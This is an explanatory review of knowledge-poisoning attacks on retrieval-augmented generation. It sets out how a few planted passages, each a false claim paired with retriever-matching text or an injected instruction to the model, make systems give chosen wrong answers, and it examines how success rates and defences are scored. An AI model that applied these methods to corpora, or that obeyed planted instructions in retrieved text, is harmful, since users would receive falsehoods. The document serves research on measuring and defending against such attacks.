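# Poison budgets: how few planted passages change a retrieval-augmented answer

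## Retrieval-augmented answers and what a poison budget counts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using more than its training. A search component first fetches passages from a large collection of text, called the corpus, and the model then uses them to write its answer. The corpus might be Wikipedia, a company's internal documents or a crawl of the web. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. One advantage they noted is that much of the knowledge is stored outside the model, so replacing the corpus with a newer one changes the answers without any retraining.

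Anyone who can write to the corpus can change the system's answers. In a poisoning attack, someone adds passages to the corpus to make the system give a chosen false answer. The poison budget is the number of passages added per question, and it can be very small. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five per question to corpora of millions of passages, and the system gave the chosen false answer about nine times in ten.

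### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits every document in the corpus into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words. An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that has 768 entries in their system. They trained the encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that a question and a relevant passage have similar vectors. The operator computes the passage vectors once and stores them in an index.

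When a question Q arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the system in effect compares that vector with the vector of every passage T. Zou and colleagues write the similarity score as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages. Sim is a measure of similarity, often the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The k passages with the highest scores go to the model, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. These k passages are the context, and k is the retrieval depth.

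Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*. One passage that answers it describes the actor Sala Baker as best known for playing the villain Sauron. A keyword search would have trouble finding this passage because it never uses the words "bad guy". A trained encoder puts "bad guy" close to "villain", so the passage scores high, while a passage about Norwegian tax law scores low. If k is 5, the model receives the Baker passage and the four others that score best, and answers "Sauron" based on the Baker passage.

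The score S(Q, T) measures how well a passage T fits the question Q. It doesn't depend on whether T is true or who wrote it, so a false passage can score as high as a true one. The retriever keeps only the k highest-scoring passages, so a passage ranked k + 1 has no effect on the answer.

Retrieval sometimes misses genuine evidence even without an attacker. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of test questions. When no retrieved passage contains the answer, the model may fall back on what it learned in training, though not very reliably. Lewis and colleagues' system got 11.8% of questions right in such cases.

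### The attacker

The attacker in this research is weak in most respects. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker picks some target questions and a false target answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. The attacker can add a few passages to the corpus but cannot read it, and so doesn't know what genuine evidence those passages will compete with. The attacker also cannot query the language model or look at its parameters.

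In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and cannot query it, while in the white-box setting they have its parameters. The white-box setting can be realistic because some products come with a retriever that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give Nvidia's ChatRTX as an example.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, test a defence against the same attacker. Other papers change what the attacker knows and can do. In *Confundo* (2026), the attacker knows nothing about any part of the system and cannot query it. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker doesn't even know what users will ask and can add only one document. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) also allows only one document, but the attacker may put six questions to the public system before writing it and one afterwards.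 Succeeding with a budget of one is therefore not equally difficult in these papers, because the first six questions give the attacker information that the *Confundo* attacker lacks.

Many people can add text to a source that a RAG system searches. *InceptionRAG* (2026) mentions Wikipedia editors and people who post on public forums. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. Zou and colleagues consider an insider at a firm with a private corpus.

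Malicious edits to Wikipedia can end up in datasets even though editors often revert vandalism within minutes, because many datasets are built from periodic snapshots of the site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an outsider can predict when the snapshot will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. From past edits and reversions, the researchers estimated that well-timed malicious edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. An attacker with a budget of five needs only a handful of particular edits to survive until the snapshot, so an average over the whole encyclopedia is only a rough guide to their chances.

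Owning a website can be enough to change a retrieval-augmented answer. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* is an interview with the reporter Thomas Germain, who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on his personal site and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it. This was an easy case because the contest never happened, so his page had no genuine account to compete with. A rival reporter later published a version that put herself first, but it did not displace his.

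Most of the experiments assume the attacker has this access. *ToxicRAG* (2026) states that the attacker can append documents but cannot change or delete existing ones, and that whether any real deployment would allow appending is outside the study's scope. A poison budget measures what happens once the passages are in the corpus, not how difficult it is to get them there.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

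Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted passage. It must rank among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the target answer after reading it (the generation condition). They check the generation condition with the planted passage as the only context, reasoning that a passage that produces the target answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

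The comparison with other attacks shows what happens when a condition fails. The figures below are for Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question and k = 5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer.

| Planted text | Share of the context it filled | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question, makes no false claim | 100% | 3% |
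| Meaningless characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to a language model | 0% | 2% |
| A plausible false claim, with no extra effort to rank | 48% | 69% |
| A plausible false claim that also matches the question | 96% | 97% |

The first two attacks fill nearly all of the context but achieve nothing, because their passages give the model no reason to name the target answer. The third attack's passages never reach the model, and its 2% is roughly what stray wrong answers would produce.

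The fourth row is the most interesting because a plausible false claim about the right subject is already similar to the question, so it gets into the context fairly often without any help. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the same plain false claims filled 99% of the context and succeeded every time. An attacker's passages must still be retrieved, but sometimes this takes no extra work.

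The retrieval condition is necessary because a passage cannot affect the model's answer unless the model receives it. The generation condition is more of a rule of thumb. It is tested on the planted passage alone, so a passage that meets it may still fail when genuine passages are present. Zou and colleagues describe a failed attack on a question about who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", in which GPT-4 answered William Chatterton Dix, as a genuine passage in the context said, rather than John Newton, whom the planted passage credited.

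### Three ways to state a budget

The most useful figure is N, the number of planted passages per target question. An attacker with M target questions plants M × N passages in total. Either number can also be reported as a share of the corpus.

The same attack can seem much larger or smaller depending on whether its poison budget is counted per question or as a share of the corpus. Zou and colleagues plant five passages per question in a Natural Questions corpus of 2,681,468 passages, which is about 0.0002% of the corpus. They target ten questions in each trial, so the total is 50 passages, or about 0.002%. Edemacu and colleagues also plant five passages per question, but they target 100 questions from the same dataset. If all 500 passages are inserted together, they make up about 0.02% of the corpus. That is a hundred times the share for a single question, although each question is still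 targeted by only five passages.

Five planted passages among 2.7 million are about 0.0002% of the corpus, but such a small share is not evidence that the attack was hard or clever. The planted passages only have to outrank the few that are relevant to the target question, because nearly all the others are about something else and would never come near the top k. Adding ten million passages about unrelated subjects would cut the share to less than a quarter of what it was, while leaving the attacker's task practically the same.

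Percentages are similarly misleading when an attacker poisons a model's training data, where the model learns from the poisoned text instead of only reading it when answering. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in all of them. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text.

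The number of planted passages, N, is hard to interpret without k, the number of passages retrieved into the context. Five planted passages can fill the whole context when k is 5, but at most half of it when k is 10. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) treats one to five planted documents with a k of 10 as the typical case. Whenever k is larger than N, at least k − N of the passages in the context come from the original corpus.

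Some papers count a poison budget in documents and others in passages, so a budget of one document can be larger than a budget of one passage. A system that cuts text into 100-word blocks would turn one planted 500-word page into five passages.

### Displacement, outnumbering and overriding

Planted passages can produce the attacker's answer in three ways, which differ in what else is in the context. Suppose k is 5, the question is again who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the attacker wants the answer "Gollum".

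In displacement, planted passages fill the context and keep out the genuine evidence. All five passages in the context name Gollum, and the Baker passage ranks sixth, so it is left out. Only what the model learned in training can then counter the false answer.

In outnumbering, the context contains both planted and genuine passages, and more of them support the target answer than the correct one. For example, three passages name Gollum and two name Sauron, so the model answers Gollum.

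In overriding, the model gives the target answer even though the context contains at least as much genuine evidence as planted evidence. For example, the model answers "Gollum" when one planted passage names Gollum and four genuine passages name Sauron. Something other than the number of passages must have determined the answer, such as how directly the planted passage addresses the question.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing which answer each passage supports, as well as where it came from. A genuine passage about the filming locations, for example, doesn't support the answer "Sauron". If the context has two planted passages, one genuine passage that names the villain and two genuine ones that don't, it is a case of outnumbering even though most of the context is genuine, because two passages support the planted answer and only one supports "Sauron".

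An attack success rate alone does not show which of these happened. In Zou and colleagues' main test on Natural Questions, 96% of the passages in the context were planted, so nearly all of the 97% success rate must be due to displacement. The result is strong evidence that a model will repeat a falsehood when the context contains almost nothing else, but very weak evidence about what the model does when the context also contains the truth.

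## Five planted passages against corpora of millions

The five-passage figure comes from Zou and colleagues, who posted their paper in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. In their main test, planting five passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of target questions in three corpora, the largest with 8.8 million passages.

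### How the test worked

Zou and colleagues used three public question-answering datasets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, all from Wikipedia. Microsoft's MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from web documents that the Bing search engine collected. The researchers drew ten questions at random from each dataset, planted passages for them and recorded the answers. They repeated this with new questions until they had 100 questions per dataset.

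All the questions were closed-ended, with specific factual answers, such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible* or which mineral is the most stable at the earth's surface. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question to serve as the target, and the researchers replaced any that turned out to be right. For the mineral question, the correct answer is quartz and the target was diamond. An attack counted as a success if the target answer appeared anywhere in the system's reply. In this setting, the success rates under that rule were within five percentage points of those the researchers found by reading the replies themselves.

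Each planted passage combined a false claim of about 30 words, which supported the target answer, with text meant to get the passage retrieved. GPT-4 wrote the claims and needed only one to three attempts per passage on average.

The default retriever was Contriever, which anyone can download, and both N and k were 5. The default language model was Google's PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues repeated the test with seven others: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot model built on Llama. The system instructed each model to answer briefly from the retrieved passages, and to say it didn't know if they didn't contain the answer.

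### The results

These are the results for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever.

| Corpus | Correct without attack (PaLM 2) | ASR (PaLM 2) | ASR across eight models | Planted share of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% | 97% | 88–97% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 80% | 99% | 93–99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 83% | 91% | 89–96% | 89% |

The attack worked on a system that usually answered correctly, which should be a harder target than one that is usually wrong. On Natural Questions, PaLM 2 answered 70 of the 100 questions correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's target answer to 97 after it. The attack failed on only three questions, so at least 67 of the 70 correct answers changed to the attacker's answer. By the same arithmetic, at least 79 of 80 correct answers changed on HotpotQA and at least 74 of 83 on MS-MARCO.

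Small differences between these rates mean little, because with 100 questions a measured rate of 97% is compatible with a true rate from about 92% to 99%. More capable models did not appear safer. GPT-4 gave the target answer to 97%, 93% and 92% of questions on the three datasets, and Vicuna's smallest version to 88%, 94% and 89%.

Knowing the retriever's parameters did not consistently make the attack more successful. The share of the context that the attacker filled rose from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues write that the attack was more effective with this knowledge in most cases, but success rose in only 11 of their 24 combinations of model and dataset, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 3. The largest fall was from 91% to 74%, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MS-MARCO. The researchers suspect that tuning a passage to the retriever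 slightly distorts its meaning. There was also little room for improvement, since the simpler attack already filled most of the context.

Other changes to the setup made only a modest difference:

- With two other retrievers, success was 95% and 96% on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA with both, and 83% and 87% on MS-MARCO.
- When the smallest Llama 2 wrote the false claims in place of GPT-4, success was 92%, 96% and 79% on the three datasets.
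- A corpus of 21 million passages gave rates of 94% to 100%.
- On FEVER, a dataset where the system must judge whether the retrieved passages support a claim, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

The attacker doesn't have to guess the user's exact words either. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five ways and left the planted passages unchanged. Those passages still made up 83% of the context on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 70% on MS-MARCO. The attack's success rate fell to 87%, 93% and 79%, respectively. Rewording therefore makes the attack less effective, mostly where the planted passages are no longer retrieved, but five passages still work fairly well.

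*CPA-RAG* (2025) repeated the attack on eight models, including newer ones, again with k = 5 and no access to the retriever. The average success rate on Natural Questions was 90%, with 83% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 94% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 96% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On HotpotQA it was 100% for all eight. GPT-3.5 gave the target answer for 83% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 92% in the original test. That nine-point gap for nominally the same model is a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

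In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested models that anyone can download, using the same budget and depth. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the target answer appeared in 96 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 92 on Natural Questions. With Mistral 7B, the counts were 100 and 98. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was hardly more resistant than these smaller models, with 95 on HotpotQA. The basic result has held up in models newer than those of 2023, but none of these reruns includes a model from the current generation.

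### Five passages for five places

Suppose an attacker plants N passages, and r of them are among the k passages retrieved into the context. Precision is r/k, the share of the retrieved passages that were planted. Recall is r/N, the share of the planted passages that were retrieved. When N and k are both 5, precision and recall both equal r/5, so Zou and colleagues report a single retrieval score for each corpus.

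On Natural Questions that score was 0.96, so on average 4.8 of the 5 passages in each context were planted. Across 100 questions, that makes about 480 planted passages and 20 genuine ones. Even if those 20 had all appeared in different contexts, about 80 questions would have had only planted passages. On HotpotQA the score was 1.0, so practically none of the passages were genuine. MS-MARCO had the most genuine passages, about 55 of 500, but at least 45 of its questions still had only planted ones.

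The headline rates on all three datasets therefore measure the effect of replacing genuine passages with planted ones in the retrieved results. To resist, the model would usually have had to trust its training over the passages. A RAG system that did this routinely would lose much of its value, because operators use retrieval to supply facts that the model lacks or has learned wrongly.

The attack is still real. A user who asks the question gets the wrong answer however the attacker caused it, and it is ordinary for a system to retrieve five passages. Zou and colleagues took k = 5 from earlier work and also tested other values, finding that success falls once k exceeds N. But the 97% figure doesn't show whether five planted passages would be enough when a system retrieves twenty.

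According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. Planted passages nearly always outnumbered correct ones in the main test, so that test can't show whether the attack would work without outnumbering them.

Dahal and Xiong report the clearest case of displacement. In their HotpotQA test, five planted passages filled every context. They then deleted the planted passages and asked the model again without retrieving replacements, which left it with no passages on HotpotQA. The model stopped giving the target answer on 74 of the 79 questions where the attack had newly produced it. On Natural Questions, it stopped on 87 of 90. The planted text was therefore responsible for most of the false answers.

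Their results also suggest that the usual scoring rule overstates the attack somewhat. Without planted passages, the target answer appeared in 17 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 2 of 100 on Natural Questions. When a second language model judged whether each reply to the attack actually endorsed the target answer, the number of successful attacks fell from 96 to 77 on HotpotQA and from 92 to 59 on Natural Questions. The judge was uncertain about another 10 replies on HotpotQA and 25 on Natural Questions.

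### What each part of a planted passage does

Zou and colleagues planted each part of the passage alone on all three datasets. The figures below are success rates with PaLM 2, with the planted share of the context in brackets.

| Corpus | Retrieval part only | False claim only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3% (100%) | 69% (48%) | 97% (96%) |
| HotpotQA | 6% (100%) | 100% (99%) | 99% (100%) |
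| MS-MARCO | 2% (100%) | 57% (36%) | 91% (89%) |

Planted text that gets retrieved but makes no false claim fails on every dataset. It can displace passages the system needs to answer correctly, but making the system give a particular wrong answer requires a false claim.

How much the retrieval part helps depends on the corpus. It doubled the planted share of the context on Natural Questions and raised success by 28 points there and by 34 points on MS-MARCO. It added nothing on HotpotQA, where the false claims already filled the context without it. Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that HotpotQA questions tend to be long and to name the people or works they ask about, so any passage written to answer one will closely resemble it.

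The middle column also provides some evidence about contexts that mix planted and genuine passages. On Natural Questions, the false claims filled 48% of the places, so at most 48 of the 100 questions can have had a fully planted context. The attack succeeded on 69, so at least 21 of those successes must have come with one or more genuine passages in the context. The same reasoning gives at least 21 on MS-MARCO. This is better evidence that planted text can succeed alongside genuine text than the headline result is, but it is still limited because a genuine passage may be on the right subject without containing the answer.

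Zou and colleagues also tried replacing the false claim with an instruction telling the model what to answer, a technique called prompt injection. This succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS-MARCO, with planted shares of 73%, 99% and 75%. On Natural Questions, false claims succeeded more often than instructions (69% against 62%) while filling far fewer places in the context. Zou and colleagues add that instructions are easier for a defender to detect because they don't look like ordinary reference text.

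In the version of the attack that uses the retriever's parameters, false claims without the retrieval part filled 93% of the context on Natural Questions but succeeded only 51% of the time. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA (99% of the context, 71% success) and MS-MARCO (87% of the context, 47% success). The paper doesn't explain this odd result. If the tuning changed the wording of the claims themselves, that could explain both why they were retrieved more often and why they affected the answer less.

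### Why some attacks failed

Zou and colleagues found two reasons why the attack failed on some questions. One was that the retriever sometimes missed a planted passage and returned a genuine one instead, as with a question about the carol "What Child Is This?".

In other cases the planted text included the correct answer. One question asked for the name of the CH3COO- ion, which is acetate, and the target answer was sulfate. The planted text, written by GPT-4, claimed that the ion had been renamed sulfate and also mentioned its usual name. GPT-3.5 read this and answered "acetate". Zou and colleagues connect this to parametric bias, a model's tendency to stick with an answer it learned in training when that answer also appears in the context.

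The HotpotQA results show roughly how often attacks fail for reasons other than genuine evidence. GPT-4 did not give the target answer on 7 of the 100 questions, although its contexts held almost no genuine passages. Those failures must come from flaws in the planted text or from what GPT-4 learned in training. So few failures suggest that the model's own knowledge offers little protection once the context is full of false claims.

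### Effects on other questions

An attack that damaged many answers at once would be easy to notice. Zou and colleagues measured how far the damage spread by testing 1,000 Natural Questions queries that nobody had targeted, 100 in each of ten trials. A planted passage reached the context for three of them (0.3%), and none of the answers changed. When the attacker had used the retriever's parameters, a planted passage reached the context for 0.9% of the queries, and 0.4% of the answers changed.

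When a planted passage was retrieved for a question it didn't target, it was because the two shared a subject. For example, a question about the number of seasons of *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* retrieved a passage planted for a question about how many Death Stars there are. Random questions are therefore a lenient test, since few of them are related to a target question. Questions close to a target, such as others about the same film, would probably retrieve its planted passages more often.

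An operator who checks the system's accuracy on a random sample of questions would see almost no change after the attack, because the false answers are confined to the few questions the attacker chose. To find them, the operator would have to check those particular questions or the passages themselves.

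## How attack success is scored

An attack succeeds when the system gives the target answer, but researchers differ on what counts as giving it. The choice of scoring rule can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of model under attack. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage per question on HotpotQA and scored the same 100 replies in two ways. The target answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model classified only 35 as endorsing it.

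### Matching text

Exact match, the strictest rule, requires the reply to consist of the target answer and nothing else. It misses a successful attack whenever the model answers in a full sentence. Zou and colleagues rejected it because it would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. One of the defended systems Dahal and Xiong tested wrote replies with a median length of 170.5 words, and even a good reply of that length will almost never exactly match a short reference answer.

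Most of the figures so far come from substring matching, which counts an attack as a success if the target answer appears anywhere in the reply. This rule produces both false positives and false negatives. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the question was who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* and the target answer was John Williams. GPT-4 replied that Williams wrote it "in an alternate universe", and that in our reality it was Andrew Lloyd Webber. This correct reply counted as a successful attack because it contained "John Williams". In another case the target answer was "2" and GPT-4 wrote "two", so a successful attack counted as a failure.

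*InceptionRAG* adds a list of paraphrases for each target answer and accepts any of them, so "two" counts as a match for "2". However, replies that mention the target only to reject it still count as successes. A plain substring rule can also produce false matches for short targets, because "2" occurs in "2016" and "no" occurs in "I don't know".

### Reading the replies

People can tell whether a reply endorses an answer or only mentions it. Zou and colleagues read the replies from five models on Natural Questions and compared their own verdicts with the results of substring matching. The last two columns are for an attacker who has the retriever's parameters.

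| Model | Substring | Human | Substring (retriever known) | Human (retriever known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 92% | 99% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

The human figure is lower in eight of the ten comparisons, by up to eight points. The raters were the researchers who had designed the attack, which may have biased them toward counting doubtful replies as successes. If so, the true gap is larger than the table shows.

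Still, the two methods mostly agree here, and Zou and colleagues conclude that substring matching is reliable. That seems fair for their test, in which the model was told to answer briefly and nearly all of the context was planted. Under those conditions, a model probably won't mention the target answer and then reject it. It is much more likely to do so when the context also contains genuine evidence, or when a defence includes an instruction to discuss conflicts between passages.

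### A language model as judge

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so many recent papers use a language model to score them. Dahal and Xiong gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the question, the correct answer, the target answer and the reply, but did not tell it which defence was in use. It labelled each reply as endorsing the target answer, not endorsing it, or uncertain.

With one planted passage and no defence, the counts out of 100 were as follows.

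| Dataset | Contains the target | Judge: endorsed | Judge: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 42 | 11 |

Even if every uncertain reply were a success, the judge's totals would be 44 and 53, still well below the substring counts. The uncertain labels matter more with five planted passages, where the judge counted 33 fewer successes than substring matching on Natural Questions but labeled 25 replies uncertain. Those labels, rather than failed attacks, may account for most of the gap.

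Dahal and Xiong checked the judge against their own reading of 100 replies, without knowing which model or defence had produced each one. Of the 95 replies that had a target answer, the judge gave a definite verdict on 69, and 64 of those verdicts (93%) matched the human label. It marked the other 26 as uncertain. If those count as disagreements, agreement falls to 67%. The sample deliberately included many difficult replies, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary ones.

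Other papers report closer agreement. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* found its judge correct on 98% of 150 replies. Rerunning the judge reproduced 99.1% of its verdicts, but this shows only that it is consistent, since it can repeat its mistakes.

For *ToxicRAG*, three researchers labelled 300 cases, and the judge agreed with their majority on 285. It wrongly counted eight attacks as successes and missed seven. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the judge's success rates on the three datasets (71%, 78% and 54%) were close to those from the human labels (73%, 75% and 54%). A judge can be wrong about individual replies and still give a good estimate of the overall rate if it makes about as many errors in each direction. These results call for some caution because the judge was the same DeepSeek model that had written the planted passages.

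Judges are less reliable when they have to make finer distinctions. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) had GPT-5-mini sort replies into seven categories, and its labels matched human labels on 86.5% of 384 replies. But when it labeled a reply as both correct and pointing out the contradiction between passages, the human label agreed only about half the time.

### Replies that give both answers

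Some replies present the target answer and the correct one as equally plausible. Binary scoring counts such a reply as either a success or a failure, and neither is quite right.

In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead used four labels: the reply supports only the correct answer, only the target, both, or neither. They reported a strict success rate, which counts replies that support only the target, and an inclusive rate, which adds replies that support both. Their judge matched human labels on 293 of 300 replies.

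The two rates can be far apart. In one test, the system had several copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 debate the retrieved passages before answering, and the attacker planted one passage per question. On Natural Questions, the strict rate was 39% and the inclusive rate 64%. The system's accuracy, which also includes replies that support both the correct answer and the planted one, was 55%. A quarter of the replies therefore counted as both correct answers and successful attacks. When the same model answered from the passages without a debate, both success rates were 82%. The choice of rate therefore matters more when a system hedges more often.

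Korn counts an attack as successful only if the reply conveys the target answer and does not give the correct one. This excludes hedged replies, so Korn's success rate is closer to Wang and colleagues' strict rate.

### When the target answer appears without an attack

The clean base rate is the share of replies that contain the target answer even when nobody has planted any passages. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was the 17% on HotpotQA and 2% on Natural Questions mentioned earlier. Mistral 7B had similar rates in Dahal and Xiong's tests, at 19% and 5%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a rate of 8% on HotpotQA.

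HotpotQA's higher rate is probably related to its questions. Some ask which of two people or works fits a description, so a good reply may well name both. Others have yes-or-no answers, and a system that gets one wrong will give the target answer even without an attack.

Dahal and Xiong use two definitions to separate these cases from the attack's real effect. A success is newly induced if the reply contains the target answer after the attack but not before. A newly induced success is also injection-dependent if the target answer disappears when they delete the planted passages and ask again.

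With one planted passage on HotpotQA, 60 replies contained the target answer, but 14 of those had also contained it before the attack, leaving 46 newly induced. Of the 46, 45 were injection-dependent, which is strong evidence that the planted passage caused them. The correction is much smaller on Natural Questions, where 64 replies contained the target, 62 were newly induced and 60 were injection-dependent. These counts use substring matching, so they may include replies that mention the target only to reject it.

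*ToxicRAG* also gives its judge the reply from before the attack, and the judge does not count a success if that reply already matched the target. Korn removed 229 questions whose supposedly false target was also a fully valid answer. A language model made those decisions with no human review. Korn kept another 110 questions where the target partly overlapped with a valid answer.

### Which questions to count

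Zou and colleagues calculate the attack success rate over all 100 target questions, including the 30 on Natural Questions that PaLM 2 got wrong before the attack. This is the right denominator for estimating how often users will see the attacker's answer. To measure how often an attack turns a correct answer into a false one, it makes more sense to count only the questions the system answered correctly beforehand.

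A second choice is whether to count questions for which the system never retrieved the planted passage. Korn reports all four combinations, using one planted passage per question and k = 10. The figures below cover two attacks on an ordinary RAG system answering 921 Natural Questions queries. One attack used a plain false passage. The other, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used passages that match the question and cast doubt on sources that give the correct answer.

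| Questions counted | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, optimised passage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Planted passage retrieved | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| Correct before the attack | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Both conditions | 49.3% | 81.9% |

The choice of denominator hardly changes the optimised attack's success rate, because the system almost always retrieved its passage. The plain passage reached the context for only about 61.5% of questions, so its success rate is about a third when measured over all questions and about half when measured over only those where it reached the context.

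Counting only the questions that the system answered correctly without an attack makes little difference here, because it answered 92% of all questions correctly. Korn also tested a debate system that answered only 56.6% correctly without an attack. For that system, counting only those questions lowered the optimised attack's success rate from 51.9% to 45.5%.

*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) splits the overall rate into two parts: how often the planted document is retrieved, and how often the attack succeeds once it has been. If an attack can succeed only through a retrieved document, then

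overall success = retrieval rate × success rate after retrieval

For Korn's plain passage, this gives 0.615 × 0.521, or about 32.0%, compared with a measured 32.8%. The 0.8-point difference is consistent with the clean base rate, since a few replies will contain the target answer even when the planted passage is missing.

Researchers can also skip retrieval and put planted passages into the context themselves. When Zou and colleagues did this with k = 5 and all five passages planted, the attack succeeded on 100% of Natural Questions targets and 99% of MS-MARCO targets. When the system had to retrieve the passages itself, the rates were 97% and 91%, so most of the attack's failures on MS-MARCO seem to have come from retrieval. Inserting passages by hand tests how persuasive they are, but it overstates what an attacker would achieve if some of them would not have been retrieved.

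Tests of defences sometimes use another denominator. *InceptionRAG* reports a bypass rate, the share of attacks successful without a defence that still work when it is switched on. If an attack succeeds on 80% of questions without the defence and has a bypass rate of 50%, it still works on 40% of all questions. The bypass rate leaves out any question on which the attack succeeded only with the defence on.

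### How the rule changes the ranking of defences

Dahal and Xiong tested three defences on the same retrieved passages. KeywordAgg has the model answer from each passage separately and combines the results. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then tries to resolve remaining conflicts. The third defence instructs the model to be cautious. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100 with one planted passage, first by substring matching and then by the judge. The number of answers the judge labelled uncertain is in brackets.

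| Defence | HotpotQA, substring | HotpotQA, judge | Natural Questions, substring | Natural Questions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Caution instruction | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

TrustRAG looks useless on HotpotQA and slightly worse than KeywordAgg on Natural Questions when attacks are scored by substring matching. By the judge's count, it is the best defence on both. This would hold even if all of TrustRAG's uncertain replies were counted as successful attacks, since its totals would be 21 and 18, still below KeywordAgg's 34 and 20.

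The researchers read some of the HotpotQA replies to find out why. TrustRAG had stopped 20 successful attacks and introduced 20 new ones, according to substring matching. The researchers confirmed 16 of the 20 stopped attacks but only 6 of the 20 new ones. In the other 14, the reply mentioned the target answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence, so substring matching wrongly counted it as a successful attack.

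A low attack success rate doesn't show that a defence is useful. Most papers count a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that refuses every question has a success rate of zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) makes this point and notes that none of the papers it reviewed reported how often a defended system refused. It is still unclear whether TrustRAG is useful. When Dahal and Xiong asked the judge whether TrustRAG's replies to 200 unattacked HotpotQA questions were correct, the judge was uncertain about 147.

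Changing the scoring rule does not always change the ranking. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) scored its defence by what it calls exact match and then again with a language model as judge. The numbers changed but the pattern stayed the same. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because both methods count any reply that includes the answer as a success, so both could make the same mistake as substring matching.

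The way researchers save replies can affect the measured success rate. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's final reply. Scoring those lines on HotpotQA gave 23 successful attacks with one planted passage and 26 with five, but the full replies contained the target answer in 60 and 91 cases, respectively.

### Sampling error

All of these rates come from a sample of questions, often just 100, which is why a measured 97% is compatible with a range of true rates. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly this close to 100%, and here gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids that problem:

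(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

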